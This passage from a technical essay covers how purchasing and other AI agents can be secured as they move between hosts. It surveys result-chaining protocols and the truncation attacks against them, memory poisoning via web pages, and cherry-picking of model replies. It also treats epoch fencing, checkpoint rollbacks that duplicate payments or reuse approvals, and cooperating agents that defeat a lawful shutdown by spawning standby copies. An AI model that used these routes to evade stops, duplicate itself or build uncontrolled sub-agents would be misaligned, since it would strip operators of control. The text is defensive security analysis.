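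For a language-model agent, an appraisal function can check numbers, supplier lists and hashes of fixed instructions, but it has no comparable rule for a sentence such as "Purchasing has approved a higher price". A second model could search the memory for suspicious passages, but a forged note can have the same wording as a genuine one. Testing where a note came from is probably more useful. An agent whose memory contains notes the operator has not signed might be allowed to collect quotes but not to place orders.

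### Keys that the agent erases

Bennet Yee's group at UC San Diego built a mobile agent system called Sanctuary. In a 1997 report from that project, Yee defined a modest goal called forward integrity, which means that the results an agent collected before reaching a malicious host should remain trustworthy.

Yee's method uses partial result authentication codes. The agent leaves home with a secret key $k_1$, and the manufacturer keeps a copy. At each host, the agent computes a keyed checksum of the result $o_i$. It then hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key before moving on:

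$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(o_i), \qquad k_{i+1} = h(k_i).$$

Anyone who has $k_2$ can compute $k_3$, but nobody can compute $k_2$ from $k_3$. The agent holds only $k_3$ when it reaches C, so C can change the price in B's entry but cannot produce the matching checksum. If C deletes B's entry and leaves its own, the manufacturer will regenerate the keys from $k_1$ and find no entry for $k_2$.

The weakness is that the agent erases its keys on someone else's computer. A can copy $k_1$ before the agent erases it and later give the copy to C, which can then compute $k_2$ and rewrite B's entry. The same thing can happen if the agent visits A twice. The NIST report calls this the method's most serious limitation. It adds that only the originator can check the codes, so nobody notices tampering until the agent returns home. An enclave would largely prevent hosts from copying the keys.

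### Chained signatures

Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü proposed in 1998 that each host should sign its result with its own private key, which the agent never carries. Al-Jaljouli (2004), in *A Proposed Security Protocol for Data Gathering Mobile Agents*, sets out the formulas for several versions. In the basic one, host $i$ encrypts its offer $o_i$ and a random number $r_i$ so that only the manufacturer can read them. It then adds a link $h_i$ and signs the whole entry:

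$$O_i = \mathrm{Sig}_i\big(\mathrm{Enc}_0(o_i, r_i),\, h_i\big), \qquad h_i = H(O_{i-1}, S_{i+1}).$$

$H$ is a hash function and $S_{i+1}$ is the identity of the next host, so every link ties an entry both to the one before it and to the agent's next stop. The manufacturer starts the chain with a dummy entry, $O_0$, that names A as the first stop. The three suppliers then compute

$$h_A = H(O_0, B), \qquad h_B = H(O_A, C), \qquad h_C = H(O_B, \text{home}).$$

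C can't read B's price or change it without invalidating B's signature. A's link names B as the next stop, so the check fails if C removes B's entry and attaches its own to A's, or if C deletes everything after A's entry and sends the agent home. Any host on the route can make these checks.

A cannot change its own quote later without detection either, because B's link contains a hash of A's entry. The 1999 NIST report concluded that a host could not modify its entry without invalidating the chain, even with another host's help. But this holds only while the later entries remain in the chain.

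Suppose A and C conspire. A signs a new entry that names C as the next stop:

$$h'_A = H(O_0, C), \qquad O'_A = \mathrm{Sig}_A\big(\mathrm{Enc}_0(€38, r'_A),\, h'_A\big).$$

C deletes the old entries from A and B and adds its own with the link $H(O'_A, \text{home})$. Every signature is valid and every link names the right successor. The manufacturer sees quotes of €38 and €37 and buys from C. The only evidence in the record that the agent visited B was the entry that C deleted. *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* (Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, 2004) calls defense against such truncation one of the hardest security problems for agents that choose their own route. If the manufacturer had fixed the route in advance, it would notice that B was missing.

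### Roth's criticism and the repairs

In *Programming Satan's Agents*, Roth (2001) tried to break published protocols and found flaws in those of three research groups, including Karjoth's. Some of the broken protocols relied on secure coprocessors. Roth also proposed ways to strengthen the protocols.

Al-Jaljouli describes an attack that tricks an honest host into decrypting a secret for the wrong agent. It works against a protocol called targeted state, in which an agent carries secrets that only particular hosts can decrypt. Suppose the manufacturer encrypts its price limit for its rented server, signs the encrypted text and gives it to its agent. A supplier that gets hold of the agent can remove the signature, copy the encrypted text into its own agent, add its own signature and send that agent to the rented server. The server decrypts the limit, as the protocol requires, and the supplier's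 agent brings it back to the supplier. The attack succeeds without breaking the encryption because nothing ties the encrypted text to the manufacturer's agent. One remedy is to bind a secret to a hash of the agent's code and to a number unique to that journey.

Cheng and Wei proposed a defense against truncation in 2002. Each host has to get its predecessor to countersign its entry before it sends the agent on. Zhou and colleagues report that this still fails on some routes that loop, such as from X to Y and back to X, because X is then both Y's predecessor and its successor. In their own version, each host also creates a temporary key pair, with public half $\mu_i$ and private half $\bar\mu_i$. From the second host onward, an entry has the form

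$$O_i = \mathrm{Sig}_{\bar\mu_{i-1}}\Big(\mathrm{Enc}_0\big(\mathrm{Sig}_i(o_i, \mu_i, \sigma_{i-2}, \sigma_{i-1}),\, r_i\big),\; h_i,\; \mu_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma_{i-1}$ and $\sigma_{i-2}$ are the signed links of the two preceding hosts, and $h_i$ now also includes $r_i$. The outer signature is the predecessor's countersignature. The host's temporary public key appears twice, once in the open and once inside the part that only the manufacturer can decrypt. If X replaces Y's key with one of its own, the two will not match.

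In the example, A is the first stop, so the manufacturer countersigns A's entry. It does this only once per journey, so A cannot produce a second entry that names C. Further along a route, truncation requires the attacker to collude with both the host that rewrites its entry and that host's predecessor. The drawbacks are that each host has to wait for an answer from the previous one and learns the identities of the last two suppliers the agent visited.

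Al-Jaljouli suggests instead that the agent ask each host to erase from its memory everything it learned from running the agent. Al-Jaljouli acknowledges that a host may ignore the request, but proposes using a log of the agent's execution to detect this. That seems doubtful, since a log of what the program did cannot show whether the host copied the disk beforehand. Al-Jaljouli analyzed the protocol with a formal verification tool and found no attacks, but that result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about what hosts can remember.

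A simpler remedy is to keep part of the record outside the agent. According to the NIST report, Yee suggested having a trusted third party timestamp a fingerprint of each result. A and C could still remove B's entry from the agent, but its fingerprint would remain in the third party's log. Yee worried that the agent might have to wait at every host for the next timestamp, but this is a smaller concern now that a service can issue one in well under a second.

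### Running the agent again

Signatures protect the entries in the record, but C could also make the agent compute the wrong thing, for instance by having it skip the price comparison. To catch this, someone has to run the agent again and check whether it ends up in the same state.

Vigna proposed in 1998 that each host keep a trace of the agent's execution. The trace only has to record values that come from outside the agent, because a checker can recompute everything else. For example, if the program reads a unit price of €35, multiplies it by 20, then reads a delivery charge of €60 and adds it, the trace records only 35 and 60. Anyone with the code and the trace can work out the correct total, €760.

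Let $s_i$ be the agent's state on arrival at host $i$, $x_i$ the inputs it receives there, and $F$ the effect of running its code. An honest host produces

$$s_{i+1} = F(s_i, x_i).$$

In the procedure Hohl describes, each host signs hashes of the trace and of the resulting state, and sends them on with the agent. The next host returns a signed receipt for the state, so that it cannot later claim to have received a different one. If the owner becomes suspicious after the agent returns, it requests the traces, starting with the first host's. The owner checks each trace against its hash, reruns the agent with the recorded inputs and compares the results. The first host whose signed result differs from the recomputed one has cheated.

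The owner checks only after becoming suspicious, and by then the agent may have carried a false state to several honest hosts. Hohl's own protocol therefore makes the next host check every session immediately. Host $i$ sends the next host the agent's starting state $s_i$, its inputs $x_i$ and its final state. The previous host has signed the starting state, and host $i$ signs the final one. The next host verifies both signatures and computes $F(s_i, x_i)$, called the reference state. If this differs from the final state it received, it stops the agent and sends the evidence to the owner.

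Hohl tested this on a route of three hosts, with only the middle one untrusted. Running time rose from 304 to 584 milliseconds for a very small agent, and from 27.5 to 36.9 seconds for one that did a lot of computing, mainly because the second agent's main routine ran four times instead of three. Hohl expects running time to roughly double if every host on the route is untrusted.

Two neighboring hosts can still cheat together. If B falsifies the state and C confirms it, the manufacturer will check only what C did, starting from the false state. Hohl proposes having several hosts repeat each session. With $n+1$ hosts, one honest host is enough to expose $n$ dishonest ones. The protocol signs states but not the route, so a manufacturer worried that A and C might leave B out would also need a chained record.

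An even more basic problem for rival suppliers is that C can't check B's session without seeing everything B's stock system sent the agent, including the price that the chained signatures were supposed to hide.

The table shows what happens if C acts alone and the manufacturer does the checking when the agent returns. It assumes that the signed record contains only the quotes, not the agent's other notes.

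| What C does | Result codes | Chained signatures | Re-running C's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises B's price in the record | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Deletes B's entry and leaves its own | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Adds a false note to the agent's other memory | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Makes the program skip the price comparison | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Quotes the agent more than it charges other customers | Missed | Missed | Missed |
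| Copies the agent's price limit for later use | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows follow from limits that Hohl states. Comparison with a reference state cannot reveal that a host lied about an input, because the checker uses the same false input. It also cannot reveal that a host read the state, because reading does not change it.

### Signed memory can still be wrong

These protocols are designed for records that only grow, but an agent like OpenClaw keeps rewriting its memory file. To protect that memory with chained signatures, a developer would have to turn it into a log, where the agent revises a note by adding a new one instead of editing the old one. Long-running agents also condense their notes to save space. A signature on the summary shows which host produced it, but someone would have to compare the summary with the original notes to check its accuracy.

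Some current software already keeps a log of this kind. Diagrid, a company that sells tools for running AI agents, describes how version 1.18 of Dapr, a toolkit for distributed programs, signs the history of a workflow. A helper program running beside the agent signs each batch of events $E_j$ together with a hash of the previous signature:

$$\sigma_j = \mathrm{Sig}\big(E_j, H(\sigma_{j-1})\big).$$

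Diagrid argues that such a history has to travel with the work when one agent hands it to another, because otherwise the evidence stops at the handover. Karjoth and colleagues chained the entries of different hosts for much the same reason. But if the entire history is signed with one key, whoever controls that key can cut the history off at any point and sign a new ending. An outside party that has kept the latest signature would notice the change.

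Even a perfect chain of signatures can preserve a harmful note. Suppose that while the agent is on the rented server, it reads a web page containing the sentence "Buyers using this portal have a limit of €400" and saves it as a fact. The rented server is honest and signs the new memory, every later host finds the signature valid, and the agent starts accepting quotes of €90. This attack is called memory poisoning, and it doesn't require access to the host. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, the 2026 study of OpenClaw-like agents, examines how such content can enter memory silently while an agent runs in the background.

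An operator can limit the damage by recording the provenance of each note, meaning where it came from, and refusing to let notes from untrusted sources change a price limit. But the agent also writes notes of its own. If it reads the web page and concludes "Our limit is now €400", a simple label would show the agent as the source. A stricter rule gives each new note $m$ the lowest trust level $\tau$ of anything the model had in front of it when it wrote the note:

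$$\tau(m) = \min_{x \,\in\, \text{input}} \tau(x).$$

OpenClaw puts its workspace files into the model's input on every turn, so a single untrusted note would soon reduce everything the agent writes to the lowest trust level. The rule works better in a harness that shows the model only the notes it needs for the task.

### Repeating a model's work

Hohl defines an attack as a difference between what a host does and what an honest host would have done with the same state and resources. This assumes that honest hosts all get the same result, but a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two honest runs can end in different states. Even with the random choice turned off, runs can differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time. A tiny difference can change one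 word and possibly everything after it, so a checker that compares hashes would flag honest hosts as attackers.

A checker can treat the model's reply as an input, like a price or the time of day. The host records each reply, and the checker runs the harness again with the recorded replies. This can show that the harness made exactly the tool calls in the replies, but not that the replies are genuine, because the host could have written them itself. To rule that out, the model provider would have to sign each reply together with a hash of the request.

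A dishonest host could still ask the model the same question many times and record only the answer it likes. If the agent had a 5% chance of accepting a bad offer on each attempt, the chance that it would accept at least once in 50 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Every recorded reply would carry a valid signature, but the provider could expose the trick by numbering the calls made with each key, because the 49 missing replies would leave a gap in the numbers.

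If the model runs on the host, the checker can feed the recorded reply into its own copy of the model and see how likely each word was. A reply from a different model, or one the host wrote by hand, will often contain words that the right model would almost never produce. The check tolerates small rounding differences, and it is faster than generating a new reply because the model can process the whole text at once. The result is a statistical judgment, though, and a host that picks the most convenient of 50 genuine replies will pass.

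A checker can also compare decisions rather than wording. If the agent chose C, the manufacturer could rerun the choice ten times and see how often the model picks B. That would reveal an unusual choice but not a poisoned memory, since all ten runs would use the same false note.

### Correcting the agent

When the manufacturer discovers that the limit should be €40, it can edit the memory file. Tampering would also be an edit to this file, so the harness needs to verify who is making the change. It could accept a new price limit only in a message signed by the manufacturer that contains the agent's identity, the note to replace, the new text and a version number. The version number lets the harness reject an old correction that a host resends. On an unsealed agent, the host can disable this check, as it can anything else in the harness.

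Deleting a note from a chained log breaks the later links. A developer can avoid this by hashing each note together with a random number, putting only the hash, $H(m_i, r_i)$, in the chain, and storing the text and the number separately. The manufacturer can then erase both and add a signed entry withdrawing the note, while the old hash stays in the chain and keeps the later links valid. If the hash didn't include a random number, anyone could recover a short note, such as a price limit, by hashing every plausible price.

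Replacing the limit may not be enough, because the agent has been working with the wrong one. Suppose it accepted a quote of €90 from a fourth supplier, D, then noted that D's prices were acceptable, and later wrote in a summary "Use D for urgent orders". The summary doesn't mention the limit, so a search for "€400" will not find it. To trace such notes, the harness has to log which notes were in the model's input each time it wrote a new one. The notes to review after a bad entry $e$ are then

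$$D(e) = \{\, m : \text{a path } e \to \dots \to m \text{ exists} \,\},$$

where an arrow from one note to another means that the model had the first in its input when it wrote the second. In OpenClaw's case, $D(e)$ may well include everything the agent wrote after the error. The log also shows only that a note could have influenced another. To find out whether it did, the manufacturer could rerun the decision several times with the bad note and several times without it.

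Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids this investigation, provided the operator knows when the error began. The operator can use a signed log to date a false note that the agent picked up while moving between hosts. But if the wrong limit was already in the file when the agent left the laptop, every checkpoint since then contains it. Going back also discards good work, such as genuine quotes from A and B. The manufacturer could restore the last clean checkpoint and then add back the later notes that are not in $D(e)$.

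Neither method takes back an order that the agent has placed, and a restored agent may place it again because its restored state has no record of the first one. Hohl suggests a precaution for the checking protocol that would help here too. A host may start running an agent before it finishes checking the previous session, but it should wait for the result before letting the agent do anything irreversible. A purchasing agent could collect quotes during the check but place no orders until it passes.

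The manufacturer should also test whether the correction worked, since a note it missed may still affect the agent. It could remove the credentials from a copy of the agent, give the copy a series of quotes above €40, and see whether it refuses them. The test should start in a new session, because an old conversation may still contain the wrong limit. The model's answers vary, so a few refusals prove little. If the agent refuses in all of $n$ independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or about 3% after a hundred refusals.

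Finally, the correction has to reach every copy of the state. In the earlier example, the copies include the agent on the supplier's server, the old files on the laptop and the rented server, and any notes that the sub-agent received. The manufacturer can use a signed record of the route to find out which hosts the agent visited, but not how many copies each host made. An honest host can confirm the correction by returning a signed hash of the new state. This proves that the host has the corrected version, but the host may still have the old one in a backup. If an administrator restores that backup next month, the restored agent will treat €400 as a price it can pay for a valve.

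## Moving an agent without leaving a second copy running

To move an agent, the old host sends a copy, the new host starts it, and somebody stops the original. If that last step fails, two agents run with the same memory, the same unfinished tasks and often the same keys. Suppose the purchasing agent still has to order 20 valves when it moves from the rented server to the supplier's. If the original keeps running, both copies place the order and the manufacturer gets 40 valves.

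An operator cannot tell an agent's authorized successor from an unauthorized copy by checking an identifier or a password, because both agents have them. Questioning the agents doesn't help either, because both remember the same past. Zhao and Zhao point out that an unauthorized copy may answer questions about its identity correctly, while the authorized successor may behave differently. The successor is distinguished by the operator's choice that it continue, and somebody has to record that choice outside the copied files.

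Stopping the old copy before starting the new one leaves a gap in which no agent is working, but this is usually a smaller problem than having both active for a while. Wactorz, the system for homes and factories by Kasnesis and colleagues, stops the agent first. If the new machine never confirms that the agent has started, the central machine tells it to drop the agent, then restarts the agent on the original machine. But the new machine may have started the agent and lost its connection before it could confirm. The instruction to drop the agent may then not arrive either, leaving both copies running. Adding more confirmations cannot remove this uncertainty, because the last message can always get lost.

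A fence makes services and programs refuse the old copy's work, so no one needs to be certain that the old copy has stopped.

### Six phases and a counter

Zhao and Zhao's protocol has six phases. For the purchasing agent's move to the supplier's server, they would look like this:

1. Quiesce and fence. The agent on the rented server takes no new tasks and finishes or cancels what it is doing. The software raises the epoch, say from 7 to 8, so that anything that checks epochs now refuses work marked 7.
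2. Checkpoint. The software saves the agent's identity, memory and pending tasks, and records which version of its code it runs. The checkpoint can refer to secrets without containing them.
3. Validate. Before anything changes on the supplier's server, the software checks the hashes and the agent's lineage, and whether the new host can do what the tasks require.
4. Bind. The new host connects the agent to a model, chat accounts and credentials.
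5. Rehydrate. The new host installs the saved state and opens fresh sessions. It admits no work until the state is complete.
6. Verify and resume. After a health check, the new copy takes epoch 9, finds out what happened to any action whose outcome is unclear, and continues the same tasks.

The fence has to come before the checkpoint. Otherwise the old copy could order the valves after the software saved its state, and the new copy would order them again because its memory has no record of the first order.

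Each request carries the epoch $e$ of the copy that sent it. A program that guards an action, such as sending a message, keeps the current epoch $E$ and acts only if $e = E$. This check stops the old copy even if it froze in the middle of a request and starts running again an hour later with no record of the move. The guard may also refuse a legitimate request that the network delayed until after the epoch changed, which is one reason the new copy has to check for requests whose outcomes are unclear before it resumes work.

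The count must not go backward when an agent returns to a machine it has used before. In Enoch, the open-source software in which Zhao and Zhao implemented the protocol, the next epoch has to exceed both the host's own last value and the value that arrives with the checkpoint:

$$E_{\text{new}} > \max(E_{\text{host}}, E_{\text{checkpoint}}).$$

Suppose the laptop last ran the agent at epoch 5 and the agent returns with a checkpoint marked 10. If the laptop continued from its own count, it would choose 6, which an old copy may already have used.

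Some state cannot move with the agent. In Wactorz, an open network connection or an object of a type that the agent itself defined blocks the move, just as an open camera does. If the operator forces the move, the software leaves these items behind and lists them. The central machine sends out some trained models but never accepts them back, because their file format can run code when a program loads it. An agent that has to return needs to keep its model in a safer format.

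### What the trials tested

Zhao and Zhao moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which replaced both model and harness, and finally from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity, memory, code version and the identifiers of 22 past tasks through these moves, which spanned epochs 8 to 14. It had no unfinished work at the time, so a separate trial tested moving an agent partway through a task. That agent tidied up four records on the laptop, paused, moved to the desktop and added up the totals correctly, and the old installation would not restart.

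A more systematic study sent an agent from Codex to the Muse assistant and back. The agent computed a subtotal in Codex, multiplied it in Muse and recalled the result back in Codex. All five round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five controls that did the same task without moving. Across the whole study, including a qualification run and a planned failure, the software retired 14 installations after export, and none of the 14 would run again.

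In the planned failure, a supervisor program killed the agent's worker process after the worker sent a request to Muse but before the reply came. The software paused the task with its checkpoint intact, and a new worker resent the request under a new attempt number. The software rejected a reply that arrived for the old attempt, and the task finished once.

These results are encouraging for simple arithmetic under close supervision, with an operator passing messages to Muse by hand. Even if the five round trips count as independent trials, five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The planned failure happened at a convenient moment, while the agent was waiting for an answer. A crash halfway through a payment would be harder to handle. Zhao and Zhao did not test such a crash or a detached copy.

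### Who keeps the old copy retired

Enoch automatically rejects old epochs within a single installation, but between hosts it relies on operators to make sure only one copy is running. An operator who decides that no new copy is active can cancel an export and remove the old copy's fence, but the software does not check the new host to confirm this. Remote services such as Slack and Telegram do not check Enoch's epochs, and neither would the purchasing platform.

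The guarantee therefore does not cover a detached copy with working credentials. A backup that the rented server made the night before the move contains no fence, because the fence did not exist yet. If somebody starts that backup on another machine, only a service that rejects its credentials or epoch can keep it from acting.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) reduces the reliance on people by keeping the record of who may act in a shared directory. The directory names one writer, the copy that may change the agent's official state. In a handover, the directory first removes the old writer and raises the epoch. It names the new writer in a later step, so a crash between these steps leaves no writer rather than two. If the new host never responds, the operator can choose another, which raises the epoch again. The abandoned host cannot take over if it wakes up later. This would solve the missing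 confirmation problem in Wactorz, provided both hosts have to go through the directory.

He and Yu checked their rules with a program that explored every sequence of up to seven steps in a small model of the system. It reached 2.8 million states and found no violation. The check does not cover longer sequences or faults in a real database. The directory also controls only the agent's official state, so an old copy that has lost the right to update its memory can still send an email if it has the password.

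Sealed agents need a different kind of fence, because a hostile host can restart an enclave from old files. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can happen after a move. An enclave can protect its saved state with a hardware counter that only goes up. Each time it saves, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file, and after a restart it accepts only a file whose value matches the counter. But the counter belongs to one machine. If the enclave saves its state at counter value 1 and then moves to a machine with its own counter, the old machine's counter still stands at 1. The old host can then restart the enclave from the old file, and two copies run.

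An earlier design set a "stopped" flag in the old enclave. If the flag is only in memory, a restart clears it. If it is on disk, the agent can never return to that machine, because a legitimate return looks the same as an attack. Alder and colleagues instead destroy the old machine's counters before any state leaves it, so the old file no longer matches any counter. The new machine starts a fresh counter and adds the old value to it. If the old counter stood at 7, the new one counts as $7 + 0$, and the next save gets number 8. If the agent returns to the first machine, it gets a fresh counter there too.

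Their design also restricts where the agent can go. A helper enclave on each machine checks that the other machine belongs to the same cloud provider before passing on the state. A manufacturer that wanted to send a sealed agent to its supplier would need a similar way to approve the supplier's server.

### Restoring a checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a retired agent, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what five systems save. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the agent's messages and progress. Hermes and the coding agent Cline mainly save project files. E2B, which rents out isolated machines for agents, saves a whole machine, including its running programs. One E2B snapshot can start any number of new machines, and the original keeps running after the snapshot is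 taken, so a customer who moves an agent this way has to stop the original separately.

Restoring only part of an agent's state can undermine a safety check. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the project and records in its notes that the scan passed. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the notes, the agent may release the infected version as verified.

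*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a restored agent repeats a payment, using a simulated bank that recognizes duplicates by their reference number. A conventional program retries a payment with the same number, so the bank ignores the repeat, but a language model writes the request again and makes up a new number. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without a restore. A dishonest payee who runs a service that the agent uses could exploit this by crashing the agent right after each payment.

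Developers could prevent many such duplicates by having the harness, rather than the model, generate the reference number. The harness could compute it from the task's identifier and the line of the order, for example as $H(\text{task}, \text{line})$. A restored agent that resumes the same task would then send the same number, and a seller that checks for duplicates would refuse the repeated order. This fails if the restored agent creates a new task for the same valves.

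A restored checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, lets the agent do it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent still has the single-use approval and no memory of using it, so the employee points it at a different customer. In the experiment, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused every attempt at reuse. They propose software that logs irreversible actions and uses a second model to compare later requests with the log. It would return the old result for a repeated request and block a changed one until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They had not yet built it, and the second model could misjudge a request.

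Approvals are a particular risk during a move because an agent may be waiting for one when it leaves. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested what happens when several processes resume the same paused run after a person has approved an action. In most tests each process carried out the action, so five processes would act five times on one approval. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten runs. The duplication stopped when each process first had to claim the approval in a shared database, which let one proceed and blocked the others before they acted.

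He and Yu's rule for restoring an agent follows from the same idea. The restored version becomes a new entry in the agent's history, after everything that has happened since the checkpoint. The operator can restore old content for selected parts, such as the memory, but the agent's permissions, the list of withdrawn credentials and the epoch keep their current values. The manufacturer could bring back last week's clean memory without reviving last week's access token.

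### Budgets that do not multiply

Sometimes an operator wants two copies, such as one that buys valves and one that buys pumps. If each inherits the original's permissions, together they are allowed more than the original was. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and has two successors. Each successor passes a check that it stays within the original's limit, but together they can spend 200.

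Zhu and Wang put the budget in a ledger outside the agents. If $G$ is the original grant, $c$ the amount already spent and $b_i$ what each active copy may still spend, the ledger enforces

$$c + \sum_i b_i \le G.$$

Suppose the manufacturer grants €10,000 and the agent has spent €4,000 when the operator splits it in two. The successors can share at most €6,000, say €3,500 for valves and €2,500 for pumps. The ledger retires the original in the same step that activates the successors, so all three can never spend at the same time. If the operator instead returns to a checkpoint from before the first purchase, the restored agent counts as a new generation with a new number. The €4,000 still counts as spent, even though the restored agent may have the old code.

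The ledger also gives the operator a way to stop a whole family of agents. Each generation carries a mark of its own together with the marks of all its ancestors. If $A_g$ is the set of marks that generation $g$ carries and $\text{Cut}$ is the set of marks the operator has canceled, the ledger refuses the generation's requests unless

$$A_g \cap \text{Cut} = \varnothing.$$

Canceling the original agent's mark disables every descendant at its next request, including one that has been offline for a month. The operator doesn't have to find the processes or know how many there are. An ordinary replacement retires the old agent without canceling its mark, so its successor can keep working.

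Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions through two connections to the ledger, and all 64 results matched what their rules required. Sixteen simulated crashes and 32 races between competing requests also produced no errors. Their prototype does not verify who is calling, and a real deployment would have to add that check. More importantly, the method works only if every action that matters passes through a checkpoint that consults the ledger. An agent with a password that let it log in to the purchasing platform directly could ignore its budget.

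### Taking away the power to recreate an agent

An agent can also come back because another program is supposed to keep it running. Wactorz, for instance, restarts its agents from a saved list. After repeated crashes it waits longer before each restart, up to an hour, but it never stops restarting them. An administrator who kills an agent several times and sees nothing for half an hour may wrongly conclude that it is gone.

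Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, argue that a lasting shutdown has to limit both the running agent and the authority to recreate it. They analyze an invented military computing system in which a government has lawfully stopped a dangerous workload. Five agents help run the system. From the starting state, none of them can defeat the stop alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. In the simplest case, two agents defeat it while acting within their rules. A scheduling agent classifies the workload as critical and creates a standby copy. An agent responsible for keeping critical services available then starts that copy, which the stop doesn't cover because it applied only to copies that existed when the government issued it.

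Better monitoring lets the government find and stop the new copy, but the same two agents can then start another. The shutdown lasts only if the government also revokes the authority to restart. It must do this before the halt or at the same moment, because otherwise a restart can happen between the two steps. For Wactorz, this means removing the agent from the saved list before ending its process.

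Sahoo and Shenk find that a permanent stop also has to cover the workload's successors, including those with new names. A program that cannot check whether a stop applies must refuse to restart anything, and it must refuse any workload with no recorded origin. Under these rules, a failure of the central register would also prevent harmless services from restarting. Their results, worked out by hand for a model with 36 reachable states, show that a stopped workload can be restarted, but not that this is common. Ordinary server software does restart stopped programs, however. Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers, keeps comparing what is running with a written description of what should be running, and it undoes any halt that leaves the description unchanged.

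A migration in progress can also recreate an agent after a stop. Suppose the manufacturer orders a stop just after the rented server has sent the checkpoint. The original is already inactive, so the stop appears to succeed, but a minute later the supplier's server activates the new copy. To prevent this, the stop has to raise the epoch again, so that the waiting host's permission to activate is out of date. A final shutdown would then follow the same steps as a handover, but with no host authorized to activate the agent.

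### Keeping oversight intact across the move

A migration can preserve all of an agent's memory and still leave its operator without the means to control it. Zhao and Zhao warn that moving can put an agent in a less secure environment, and require the operator to preserve or deliberately revise its permissions, handling of secrets, logging and approval rules. A task should fail if the new host lacks a capability it needs, and the agent should not automatically get any extra capabilities the host offers. For example, the supplier's server offers the purchasing agent direct access to the stock system, and someone at the manufacturer should decide whether the agent may use it.

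*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems that treats an agent and its running copy as separate objects, so the record of who delegated what continues when the copy changes. The design also requires a terminated agent to leave behind its final state and evidence. The table applies these requirements to the purchasing agent and adds the stop path, which is everything a stop command needs to reach the agent and take effect.

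| What has to reach the new host | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Permissions and spending limits | The agent does whatever the new host allows |
| Approval rules | Orders that needed a person's consent go ahead without it |
| Logging settings and the last signed log entry | The record ends at the handover, or someone can replace its ending |
| The stop path: the operator's public key, a working channel, and the rule that the agent must obey | The agent works normally but cannot receive a stop command, or ignores it |
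| The current epoch and the list of withdrawn credentials | The new host accepts an old copy or an old permission |
| A list of sub-agents and where they run | A later stop misses them |

Copying an agent's files does not preserve its command channel, which is an open connection that the new host has to set up again. The user may have relied on a chat account to stop the agent, which will keep running if it loses that account. When Zhao and Zhao moved their agent to Telegram, they confirmed that it could send a startup message, but they did not test whether it answered a message from the user, which matters more for control. Before giving the new copy credentials, an operator should send it a test stop command and confirm that it stops.

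A safeguard may also depend on something the new host doesn't have. Machines at the edge of a Wactorz network make no calls to a language model, so an agent that uses a model to screen its risky actions would lose that check if it moved to one of them. Under the rule that missing capabilities should cause failure, the agent should then stop taking risky actions.

### Successors and sub-agents

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues reached the same requirement in *Corrigibility* (2015), an AI safety paper on what goals would lead a highly capable agent to accept correction. One of their conditions is that the agent should create sub-agents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, an agent could build a helper with no shutdown button, then obey its own button while the helper continued to pursue its goals.

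They did not know of any set of goals that met all their conditions. An agent that values shutdown too little has a reason to prevent it, and one that values it too much has a reason to provoke it, perhaps by doing harm. They also doubted that penalizing an agent for building helpers without a shutdown button would be enough, because an agent that still wants to avoid correction would look for a way around the penalty.

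Later work offers partial answers. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lets the agent refuse corrections at no cost, but scores each action as if the agent had refused and adds a small bonus if it accepts:

$$R(s, a) = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accepts}].$$

$Q$ is the value that the agent's original goal assigns to taking the action in situation $s$ while refusing corrections, and $\delta$ is the bonus. By this measure, the agent loses nothing by accepting a correction, so it has no reason to avoid one. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it also gives the agent no reason to create agents that lack this property, and proposes an extension meant to pass the property on to the agents it creates. Hudson tested the basic idea in simple grid worlds and by prompting language models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that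 the chance of a violation stays bounded even for agents that create further agents, as long as the errors in what they have learned are small.

Nobody trains today's purchasing agents on such goals, so an operator has to get the same result through the harness. A migrated copy keeps the original's instructions, although a change of model may alter how well it follows them. A sub-agent is less certain to have the right instructions, because the main agent typically writes them and a short request to collect quotes from other suppliers may leave out the stop rule. The harness should therefore give every sub-agent the stop rule, the current epoch and a record of its parent, rather than relying on the model to do so. If the manufacturer's harness did not do this, the sub-agent on the rented server will keep collecting quotes with its copy of the model key after the main agent has left.

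## Finding and ending an agent that has moved

*A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems* (Baumann, 1997) describes two ways to stop an agent on a distant host, active and passive termination. In active termination, the operator locates the agent and ends it. In passive termination, the operator turns the agent into an orphan, and whichever host is running it removes it at the next check. Passive termination works even if nobody knows where the agent is, but it is usually slower, and the operator has to prepare for it before the agent leaves.

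### Stopping every copy at once

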